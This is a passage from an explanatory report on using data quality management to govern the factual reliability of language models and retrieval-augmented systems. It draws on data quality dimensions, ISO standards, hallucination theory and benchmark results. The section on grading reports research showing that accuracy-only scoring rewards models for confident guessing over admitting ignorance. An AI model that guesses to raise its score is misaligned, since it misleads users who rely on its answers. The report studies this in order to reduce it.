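# Data quality management as a way to govern the factual reliability of language models

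## Data quality management and how a language model produces an answer

Data quality management is the practice of deciding what stored data must be like to serve their users, measuring how far the data fall short, and correcting them. Banks, hospitals, retailers and government departments have done this for decades with their databases of customers, patients and transactions. Practitioners divide quality into aspects called data quality dimensions, such as accuracy and timeliness, which an organisation can define and measure separately. They also make specific people responsible for specific data, and they repeat the measurement and correction at intervals because data go out of date.

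Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to text. Organisations now ask them factual questions that an employee would once have answered from a database or a manual, and some of the answers are wrong. Data quality management already deals with wrong values in records, so it might also be able to set standards for generated answers.

Some authors have begun to apply the dimensions of data quality to language models. *From Performance to Purpose* (2026), a taxonomy for evaluating language models, lists accuracy, completeness and timeliness among the qualities to assess in a model's output. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, restate for generated text the six dimensions that industry commonly applies to records. The terms are easy to carry over, but the measurements behind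 them are designed for a record that someone can open, compare with something else and change, and a generated answer does not exist until a user asks the question. How much of data quality management still applies depends on what its measurements consist of and how a model produces an answer.

### Fitness for use

Most of the field starts from fitness for use, the view that data are good or bad only relative to what a user needs them for. A customer list with correct towns but no street addresses is good enough for a regional sales forecast but useless to a courier. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, took the idea from the literature on product quality, where the consumer judges whether a product is fit for use, and applied it to data. They identified the dimensions of data quality by asking people who used the data. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen dimensions from their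 own experience, and a few had derived them from a theory of how data can misrepresent the world.

Wang and Strong first asked 25 data users working in industry and 112 MBA students who had used data in their jobs to write down the attributes that came to mind when they thought of data quality. The subjects then looked through a list of 32 more that might prompt others. This produced 179 attributes. Wang and Strong put 118 of them into a questionnaire and mailed it to 1,500 alumni of an MBA programme, asking them to rate the importance of each from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). They got 355 usable replies. "Accuracy" and "correct" were rated most important, with means of 1.77 and 1.82.

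Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings vary together across respondents, reduced the 118 attributes to 20 dimensions. For example, it combined "readable", "clear" and "easily understood" into ease of understanding. Twenty was still too many for practical use, so Wang and Strong printed the dimensions on cards and gave them to 30 more subjects. Eighteen of these sorted the cards into categories they made up themselves. Wang and Strong then dropped five dimensions that the sorters had placed inconsistently and that the survey respondents had not ranked highly: traceability, variety of data sources, ease of operation, flexibility and cost-effectiveness. The other twelve subjects sorted the remaining 15 dimensions under four descriptions they were given, and 81 percent of their placements matched the categories Wang and Strong intended.

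Those four categories still organise much of the literature:

- Intrinsic quality covers accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation.
- Contextual quality covers relevancy, added value, timeliness, completeness and an appropriate amount of data.
- Representational quality covers interpretability, ease of understanding, and concise and consistent representation.
- Accessibility covers access itself and the security of access.

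Completeness is in the contextual group because twelve of the eighteen sorters grouped it with relevance to the task. Only four grouped it with accuracy, where Wang and Strong had originally put it.

Wang and Strong acknowledged that three respondents per attribute is fewer than factor analysis calls for, and only fourteen of the twenty dimensions stayed fully stable when they varied the number of factors. Their subjects were also American business users of the 1990s thinking about databases, which may be why traceability, the ability to follow a value back to its source, dropped off the list. Its absence is a serious loss for generated text, because a reader who cannot trace a sentence to a source has little to check it against. Keeping believability on the list is also a problem, because a language model writes fluent and plausible prose whether or not the content is right.

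The framework was useful in practice because of the questions it made people ask. Managers at one investment firm thought their data were perfect, by which they meant accurate. When they went through the dimensions with the users, they learned that users could get the wrong answer even when every number was correct. Some users could not judge the data without knowing the sources, downloads from the mainframe arrived too late for some tasks, and figures from different servers were not labelled as dollars, pounds or yen, or as thousands or millions.

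### The six dimensions and their metrics

Several of the fifteen dimensions are matters of opinion, which a database query cannot compute. Industry therefore uses a shorter list of six, promoted by the Data Management Association (DAMA), a professional body. *What is Data Quality?*, by the British intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the usual practice: an organisation writes rules that reflect how it will use the data, groups them under the six dimensions, and reports the percentage of records that pass. The table applies the list to one customer of an imaginary retailer. Its definitions and ratios follow Darapaneni and colleagues, except for timeliness. They measure a record's age against an agreed limit, and counting the records within that limit gives a ratio like the others.

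| Dimension | Meaning for a record | Metric | Defect in a customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value matches the real-world fact | Records that match a trusted reference ÷ records compared | The house number is 12, and the customer lives at 21 |
| Completeness | Required values are present | Filled required fields ÷ required fields | The e-mail field is empty |
| Consistency | The same fact agrees across systems or over time | Records that agree ÷ records compared | Billing has "Weber", deliveries has "Webber" |
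| Timeliness | The value reflects the current state when someone needs it | Records within the agreed age limit ÷ records | The customer changed her phone number last month, and the old one is still there |
| Validity | The value obeys rules of format, type and range | Records that pass all rules ÷ records | The date of birth is 31 February 1984 |
| Uniqueness | Each real-world entity has one record | 1 − (duplicates ÷ records) | The customer has two customer numbers |

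A high score on one dimension of data quality is no evidence about another, as school examples in the UK Government Data Quality Hub's *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020) illustrate. If a school has 300 pupils and holds emergency telephone numbers for 294, the field is 98 percent complete, regardless of how many of the numbers are wrong. If the school has had 500 pupils but its database shows 501 because Fred Smith also appears as Freddy Smith, uniqueness is 500/501, or 99.8 percent. In a third example, an American parent writes a child's birthday with the month first. The form accepts 09/08 because it is a valid date, but it is the wrong date when the school reads it day first, and the school admits a child who is too young.

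Darapaneni and colleagues applied the six metrics to a file of 303 heart patient records from the Cleveland Clinic, each with fourteen attributes. Six cells were empty, which made the file 99.9 percent complete. It broke none of the validity rules and contained no duplicate rows. The data were 38 years old, which is acceptable for teaching but too old for treatment. They could not score accuracy or consistency because the file contains neither a trusted reference to check accuracy against nor a second set of data about the same patients to check consistency. Nobody can therefore measure accuracy, the dimension that Wang and Strong's respondents valued most, from the data alone.

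The same exercise shows that a score can improve without any gain in knowledge. Darapaneni and colleagues filled each of the six empty cells with the most common value in its column. This raised completeness to 100 percent, but the clinic had never recorded the six added values.

Organisations often merge the separate scores into one figure, DQ = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on dimension i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights should depend on how the data will be used. For example, a hospital would weight accuracy and completeness heavily, while a trading desk would emphasise timeliness. The merged figure can hide large differences between dimensions. With equal weights, scores of 99 for completeness and 60 for accuracy average to 79.5.

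### The cycle, the roles and the standards

Measuring data does not improve it by itself. *Data Quality* (Wang, Ziad and Lee, 2002) makes measurement one step in a repeating cycle, adapted from the plan-do-check-act cycle of W. Edwards Deming, the American writer on industrial quality. An organisation defines which dimensions of quality matter and what it requires of each, measures the data, analyses the causes and costs of the shortfalls, and improves the process that produced them. It then repeats the cycle, because a customer file that suited the business last year may no longer do so. People often skip the analysis. If a file mixes three date formats, a clean-up can make them uniform, but the people entering the dates will keep mixing formats until someone changes the form or the training.

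Three roles recur in such programmes, though their names vary. The owner belongs to the part of the business that creates the data and decides how good the data must be. The *Patient Demographic Data Quality Framework*, a guide for American healthcare organisations, says that the IT department cannot make this decision alone. The data steward is responsible for the quality of data in one business area and specifies the checks. The custodian builds and maintains the systems that hold the data. Wang and colleagues illustrate why the custodian's view should be kept separate from the users'. In their example assessment, the custodian of a database scored its completeness at 7.6 out of 10, while its users scored it at 1.

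Three international standards formalize much of this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three, two of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO 8000 is a series of standards on data quality in general. Its overview (ISO, 2022) defines quality as the conformance of characteristics to requirements, so the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. For example, a start time precise enough for a calendar would be too imprecise for firing a spacecraft's engine. Other parts of the series cover governance, a process model for managing quality, assessing an organisation's maturity, and exchanging master data (the core records about customers, products and suppliers that many systems share).

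ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008) covers data "retained in a structured format within a computer system" and sorts fifteen data quality characteristics by whether they belong to the data, to the system that holds it, or to both. The fifteen include traceability, which Wang and Strong dropped. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it in force. *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, still builds on it and adds governance, usefulness, quantity and semantics.

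ISO/IEC 5259 is the most relevant of these standards to language models because it covers data for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 defines measurable characteristics for structured data, text, images and audio, and ISO (2024) describes it as building on both older standards. Part 3 sets requirements for a data quality management system, and Part 5 (ISO, 2025) addresses boards and senior managers.

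All three standards specify the quality of data. An organisation could meet every clause of ISO/IEC 5259 for a model's training text and still have no requirement for the truth of what the model generates. The Government Data Quality Hub likewise says that its framework focuses on input data and leaves the checking of analytical outputs to other guidance. This limit causes little trouble for most software. A program that adds up invoices will give the right total if the invoices are right and the program is correct. Because of how a language model works, accurate training data and correct code do not guarantee that its output will be true.

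### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model itself is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given all the tokens so far, the function computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

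pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more predictable when low and more varied when high. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and every token before it.

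To train a model, developers start with random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of positions, the model continues text well, which requires it to have absorbed a good deal of grammar, reasoning and fact. Further training on example answers and graded attempts teaches the model to answer questions. Many current models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they generate it the same way they generate the answer.

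Suppose someone asks a language model when a small engineering firm opened its second workshop, and the training text hardly mentions the firm. The model still assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It might assign 0.35 to 1987 and 0.30 to 1988, with the rest spread over other years and phrases such as "I don't know". (For simplicity, treat each year as a single token.) If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer will be 1987 every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, roughly three users in ten will read 1988. Both answers will sound equally confident, even though the workshop may have opened in 1991. The model then continues from text that includes the chosen year, so after answering 1987 it may well explain why the firm expanded that year.

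Statements to which a model assigns a high probability are often true, because accurate statements about well-documented matters are common in the training text and later training usually rewards correct answers. But nothing in the procedure requires the model to look up a value. The six filled cells in the heart data are a small-scale parallel, since a likely value replaced each missing observation and then looked like all the others. However, Darapaneni and colleagues knew which cells they had filled, whereas a model's weights contain no list of facts, with dates and sources, for a steward to inspect. A model can reproduce passages that occurred often in its training text, sometimes word for word, but in general the relation of an answer to any source record is, as Darapaneni and colleagues put it, "one of influence, not copy".

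### What retrieval-augmented generation adds

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) brings records back into the process. The system first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model doesn't rely on its weights alone. *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Müller, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. A retailer answering customers' questions about returns would go through them as follows.

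1. **Extraction.** Software pulls the text out of the retailer's policy documents, web pages and manuals. A table in a PDF may lose its column headings on the way.
2. **Transformation.** The system cuts the text into passages, or chunks, often a few hundred words long. For each chunk it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.
3. **Prompt and search.** When a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, the system computes an embedding of the question too and looks for the chunks closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖). The system then puts the best few chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives.
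4. **Generation.** The model writes its answer token by token, exactly as before, except that the retrieved passages now stand among the preceding tokens and make continuations that agree with them more probable.

Only the text given to the model has changed, and its weights stay the same. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026) describes this as separating the storage of knowledge from generation, which lets a model use current and curated information and gives the system's operators an explicit point of control. The arrangement would be familiar to a data steward, because the policy document has an owner, a date and text that somebody can correct.

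Data quality therefore matters again, and in places where a database manager would not have looked. Müller and colleagues derived fifteen quality dimensions across the four stages, some of them absent from the traditional frameworks. The new ones are concentrated in the early stages, and a defect there can cause a different kind of error later. If a column heading is lost during extraction, for example, the system can end up giving a confident answer about the wrong product. The companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported that addresses and product pages are often so similar that a system has trouble telling them apart, and they urged others to spend time preparing the data. One interviewee also found that a slight change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every question, could disrupt the whole system, a problem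 that work on the documents would not have prevented.

### What people mean by "hallucination"

Hagen, Mothe and colleagues present RAG as a way of combating "the so-called hallucination or confabulation problem". Both words usually refer to a fluent statement from a model that is false or unsupported, which are separate faults. If the model tells the customer that she has 30 days to return the headphones, but the retailer allows 14, the statement is false. If it adds that most customers choose an exchange, and none of the retrieved passages mentions exchanges, the statement is unsupported, though it may be true.

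Researchers who start from data quality have not agreed on how to classify hallucination. *From Performance to Purpose* classifies it under accuracy. Darapaneni and colleagues add a seventh dimension for generated text, groundedness, which is the share of an answer's claims that an identified source supports. They find no counterpart to it among the six classical dimensions. The choice affects what an organisation measures. An accuracy check would catch the 30 days but might pass the remark about exchanges, which a groundedness check would flag.

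Users also tend to call an answer a hallucination when the model has faithfully repeated a mistake. The retailer may have cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 last spring but left the old policy on its website, where the search step found it. This is a record error, meaning a false, missing or outdated value in a stored record or document, and the steward can fix it by taking down the page. If every document gives 14 days and the search step found the right one, but the answer still gives 30, this is a generation error, meaning a false statement that the model produced although no source it was given or trained on contains it. The steward then has nothing to correct in the retailer's files, because none of them contains the wrong figure.

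## Errors in stored records and errors in generated answers

When a data steward looks for the source of a wrong answer and finds every document correct, the ordinary idea of a data error does not explain the mistake. In *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, Wand and Wang (1994) defined that idea in enough detail to show which part of it a language model lacks.

### How a database can misrepresent the world

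Wand and Wang treat an information system as a representation of some part of the world that people can consult instead of observing it directly. For example, a manager can learn an employee's salary from the payroll database without asking the employee. They define a data deficiency as a mismatch between what a user would infer from the system and what the user would find by observing the world directly.

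To explain how such mismatches arise, Wand and Wang describe both the world and the information system by their states. A state is the set of values that all attributes have at a given time. Laws rule out some combinations of values, such as a date of leaving a firm that is earlier than the date of joining it. RW is the set of lawful states of the real-world system, and IS is the set of lawful states of the information system. Designing the information system and filling it with data creates a mapping, Rep: RW → IS, and reading it is a mapping back, Int: IS → RW. The system represents the world properly if every state in RW has at least one counterpart in IS and no two states in RW share a counterpart. If two did, a reader could not tell which state the world was in.

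Representation can go wrong in four ways:

- Incompleteness means that a real state has no counterpart in the system. A customer database that accepts only American addresses cannot represent a customer in Toronto.
- Ambiguity means that several real states share one system state. A single telephone field, with no indication of home or office, leaves the reader unsure which number she is dialling.
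- Meaningless states are system states that correspond to nothing real, such as a delivery date of 31 February.
- Garbling means that a real state is mapped to the wrong system state while the system is in use. A clerk types 12 for 21, or nobody records that a customer has moved.

Incompleteness, ambiguity and meaningless states are faults of design, while garbling is a fault of operation, which Wand and Wang attribute mostly to human mistakes. When garbling produces a meaningless value, the reader sees that something is wrong, but when it produces a meaningful but wrong value, the reader draws a false conclusion without warning.

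Late updates can cause the same problem even when every value was once correct. In Wand and Wang's example, an investment firm trades in two markets and keeps a subsystem for each. If one reports a transaction before the other, each subsystem is in a lawful state, but together they show a position the firm never held.

Each fault has its own repair. The designer can add the missing states, separate the ones that share a counterpart, or write rules that exclude the meaningless ones. For garbling, Wand and Wang recommend deliberately making more of the possible values meaningless. A check digit at the end of a customer number does this, because most mistyped numbers then fail the check and the software can reject them.

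Wand and Wang deliberately left out why people need the data and how they use them, so their theory takes the opposite approach to fitness for use. In *Intrinsic data quality dimensions*, Haug (2024) disputed some of the theory's assumptions. After a new analysis of the mappings and a case study, Haug proposed the three dimensions of accuracy, completeness and conciseness, with six associated deficiencies: inaccuracy, incorrectness, meaninglessness, incompleteness, absence and redundancy. Haug included redundancy even though Wand and Wang did not consider it a design fault for several system states to represent the same real state. But Haug still analyses mappings between states of the world and states of a system, so the revision has the same difficulty with language models as the original.

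### What is left when nobody designed the mapping

A language model has no Rep. No designer chose which weights would stand for a firm's leave policy, and no clerk entered the number of weeks. Only the part of the theory about the reader still applies. An employee reads "12 weeks" and infers something about her leave, and the inference is either right or wrong. Because Wand and Wang define a deficiency by comparing the user's inference with the world, their definition applies unchanged to a generated answer, but their classification of deficiencies applies less well.

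Generated answers can be ambiguous in the same way as stored records. For example, "You get 12 weeks" doesn't specify whether the leave is paid. Meaningless states also occur in both, for instance when an answer cites section 9 of a handbook that has eight sections. Software can catch some of these with the same kind of rule that a database uses.

Incompleteness means something different for generated answers than for stored records. A model can generate any sentence its vocabulary allows, including the true one, but it may lack the information that would make the true sentence more probable than the false ones. In that case, the information is missing from the training text or from the documents supplied with the question.

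The employee still ends up with a false belief, so the outcome is still garbling, but the usual cause is absent because nobody mistyped anything. Check digits are also mostly ineffective here, because they depend on most wrong values being recognisably invalid, and in fluent prose nearly every wrong answer is as well formed as the right one. For example, "12 weeks" passes every format and range check that "16 weeks" passes.

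### Five ways to get parental leave wrong

Suppose a firm gives 16 weeks of paid parental leave to anyone with a year's service. An employee who has been there for six years asks the firm's RAG assistant how much leave she will get, and it answers 12 weeks. This error could have at least five different causes.

| What happened | What the firm's files contain | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The document is wrong | The current handbook gives 12 weeks because an editor mistyped the figure | Record error |
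| The search step finds an old copy | The current handbook gives 16 weeks, but an outdated one with 12 is still in the index | Record error |
| The search step misses the right document | The handbook gives 16 weeks, but the model receives only pages about sick leave | Search failure, then generation error |
| The model misreads the right document | The handbook gives 16 weeks after a year's service and 12 before that | Generation error |
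| No document exists | The directors agreed on 16 weeks, and nobody wrote it down | Gap in the records, then generation error |

The mistyped handbook is the clearest example of a record error. The old copy is a little less clear, because the firm may have good reason to keep it, for example to settle claims from people who took leave under the earlier rule. In that case, the copy accurately records a past policy, and its defect is that it lacks an expiry date. The steward can fix both problems in the files.

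When the search step misses the handbook, every value in the files is correct, so the steward has no figure to fix but might help by giving the page a clearer heading. The model may have produced 12 because many other firms' policies in its training text give that number. This is still a generation error, since none of those policies described this firm.

The unwritten policy involves faults in both the records and the answer. The firm's records are incomplete, and writing the policy down would probably have prevented the wrong answer. But the figure of 12 did not come from any file, and the assistant could have replied that it had no information.

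The employee cannot tell these cases apart, because she sees the same words each time. The firm can tell them apart if it logs the passages that the search step passed to the model. The firm can also put the right page into the prompt and ask again, and if the answer is still 12, better search will not help.

### The argument that hallucination is a data problem

Someone who manages data for a living might want to treat all five causes as data quality problems. The argument would run like this:

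1. A model's answers depend on its source data, meaning its training text and any documents supplied with the question.
2. Errors in the answers come from defects in those data.
3. Removing the defects therefore removes the errors.

A language model's answers depend on more than its source data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. They note that the models receive the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes its letters harder to count. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data cannot explain why their answers differed. Missing information cannot explain the error either, because the question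 contained the whole word.

A good deal of evidence supports the premise that errors come from defects in the data. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list data failures as one of four sources of hallucination. A data steward would recognise most of these failures: incomplete coverage, noise, conflicting statements and outdated information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), summarising earlier research, adds that false continuations can become more probable than true ones when the training text states a fact rarely or inconsistently. Models also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text. The objection to the premise is that errors would remain even if the training text contained no false statements.

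### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that even in this ideal case, a model that fits its training text well must make errors of certain kinds. Their result concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, on ordinary text. A model can avoid errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text, but neither approach produces a good statistical model of language, which is the aim of pretraining.

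It divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only members of V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to members of E.

The next step is to consider an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are random members of E. Any model can serve as a judge here: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Call the share of wrong judgements err_iiv, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

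err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their frequency in the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the fit.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can err. It may accept a false statement. Such a statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output, so it counts at least twice as much among the generated errors. The judge may also reject true statements, which happens when the model gives each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model still gives all rejected statements together about the same total probability as they have in real text. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total,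 and the rest goes to false ones.

For a question about a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term of the inequality is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model misjudges 20 percent of statements about birthdays, its error rate when answering birthday questions will be at least 39 percent minus δ.

How badly a model misjudges such statements depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns, but a person's birthday can't be inferred from anything else about them, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training text. To estimate how many birthdays the model has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent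 of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then roughly 20 percent of further questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it should get at least about that share of birthdays wrong. A model that said "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would avoid these errors, but its output would no longer match the text it learned from.

The exact lower bound is 20 percent minus 2/364, δ and the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. With 100 million examples and δ near zero, the bound is 18 percent.

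Someone who holds that hallucination is a data problem can reply that a missing birthday is itself a defect, one of completeness. But organisations measure completeness against a list of required fields, and nobody can list every fact that a user might one day ask for. A birthday that appears once, in an obituary, is present, accurate and valid, and would pass every check a steward could run. The uniqueness check even points the wrong way. It treats a second copy as a fault, while models rarely err on facts such as country capitals, which the training text repeats many times. (Copying each obituary ten times would not help with the people who have none.)

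The theory does not explain every error. Academic papers are listed in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The bound also applies only to models fresh from pretraining, and developers then train them further, partly to reduce such errors.

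### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive this further training to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

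Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3.) Take the model that gave a probability of 0.35 to 1987 as the year in which a small firm opened its second workshop. If that is also its chance of being right, ordinary grading gives it an expected 0.35 points for guessing and none for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, guessing is worth 0.35 − 0.65 × 3 = −1.6 points. Some examinations for people use such penalties, among them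 India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, tests the idea by giving 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. All four models gave fewer wrong answers with the safeguard, but their accuracy scores also fell, in Gemini's case from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers and the grading applied it, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

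The same experiment shows that announcing a penalty is not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is lower than they would have scored by always answering "I don't know". They abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still far too rarely.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers and treats a trivial error the same as a dangerous one. Most tests still reward guessing, yet OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Grading therefore cannot be the only thing that determines how often models guess.

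Mohsin and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that no change in training or grading could eliminate hallucination. In their central proof, they number all possible models and questions, then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to each question differs from the output of the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question. Because this truth is constructed to contradict the models, the proof gives no reason to expect a mistake on a practical question, such as one about parental leave. Another of their proofs, about problems that no program can solve, assumes that the model must answer yes or no and cannot abstain. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

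In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decision to guess inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The unanswerable questions in their study either had no known answer or came with a passage that lacked the answer. Just before a model generated its first word, they compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the gap favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81 percent of the time. Yet the scores still favoured answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, from 11 percent for a Qwen model to 41 percent for a Gemma model.

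Nguyen and colleagues traced the lean towards answering to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the total. Those that promote answering act in the earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by themselves. The models therefore held usable information that an answer was missing, but often answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. A steward could supply the missing passage, but the models would still tend to answer the next question that lacked one.

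### Error rates when the correct document is supplied

The premise that removing defects removes errors can be tested directly by giving a model error-free documents and counting its mistakes. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) introduced a way to do this. Software fills a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then uses templates to write documents from it. The documents are correct by construction, and the right answer to every question is known. Because the facts are invented, they cannot have appeared in any model's training data.

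Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 models with downloadable weights. With each question, the model received a set of documents, at first totaling 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Some questions could be answered from a single document. Others asked about people or details that appeared in none of the documents, so the only correct reply was to say so. Roig ran every model eight times at each of four temperatures. The table shows results for eight of the models, each at the temperature where its overall accuracy was highest.

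| Model | Wrong answers when a document contains the answer | Invented answers when no document does |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| GLM 4.5 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 3.8% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.2% | 42.3% |

The column of wrong answers corresponds to the misread handbook, and the column of invented answers corresponds to the policy that nobody wrote down. Every model made both kinds of error. The median model was wrong about 12 percent of the time when the documents contained the answer, and invented an answer about a quarter of the time when they did not. Skill at one task is a weak predictor of skill at the other. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, found nearly every answer that existed but made up an answer to more than a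 quarter of the questions that had none. All the models worked from correct documents, so document quality cannot explain the differences between them.

Models made more errors when given more text, even though all of it was correct. Among the 26 models that Roig also tested with 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers to 72 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 7 percent with the shortest set. A firm that supplies its whole handbook may therefore get worse answers than one that supplies only the relevant page. Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, gave the best overall accuracy in only 60 percent of the configurations.

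These figures come from documents written from templates, which are tidier than a real company's files, and they don't cover the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Results can also shift between versions of the test. With the shortest set of documents, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* reported a rate of invented answers of 40.9 percent for Qwen3 Next 80B. Two months later, Roig found a rate of 7 percent.

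For closed models, *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all 2025 models. The models worked from a supplied source text, and another language model graded their output. These rates are not comparable with Roig's because the task and grading method differ.

### The best case for starting with the documents

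Removing defects therefore does not always remove errors. Removing them can still be good advice for a particular company, as the practitioners in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* thought, because many wrong answers in company systems originate in the documents. Access to good sources also removes most errors on simple questions. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, reports that models with web search already score near the ceiling on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. The ceiling is below 100 percent because about 3 percent of SimpleQA is probably wrong.

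The more accurate a company's model is, the larger the share of wrong answers that a steward can prevent by correcting documents. Suppose that 5 percent of employees' questions lead to a document with a wrong figure, and that the model always repeats the figure. For the other 95 percent, suppose that the search step finds the right page and the model errs as often as it did in Roig's test. With GLM 4.5, about 7 percent of all answers would be wrong, and document errors would cause about 70 percent of those. With Llama 3.1 70B, nearly 15 percent would be wrong, and document errors would cause only a third of those.

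That calculation assumes that the files contain an answer to every question. When they don't, search does not help, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess. The firm can write a new page whenever such a question comes up, but once it has put the 16 weeks in writing, the next employee may ask whether she can split them between two calendar years.

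## Accuracy and the reference an answer is checked against

To find out how often its assistant answers questions about parental leave incorrectly, a firm has to compare the answers with a reference, the standard used to judge whether an answer is right. For records, accuracy is the number that match a trusted reference divided by the number compared, and both numbers cause difficulties.

### Why accuracy is hard to score for records

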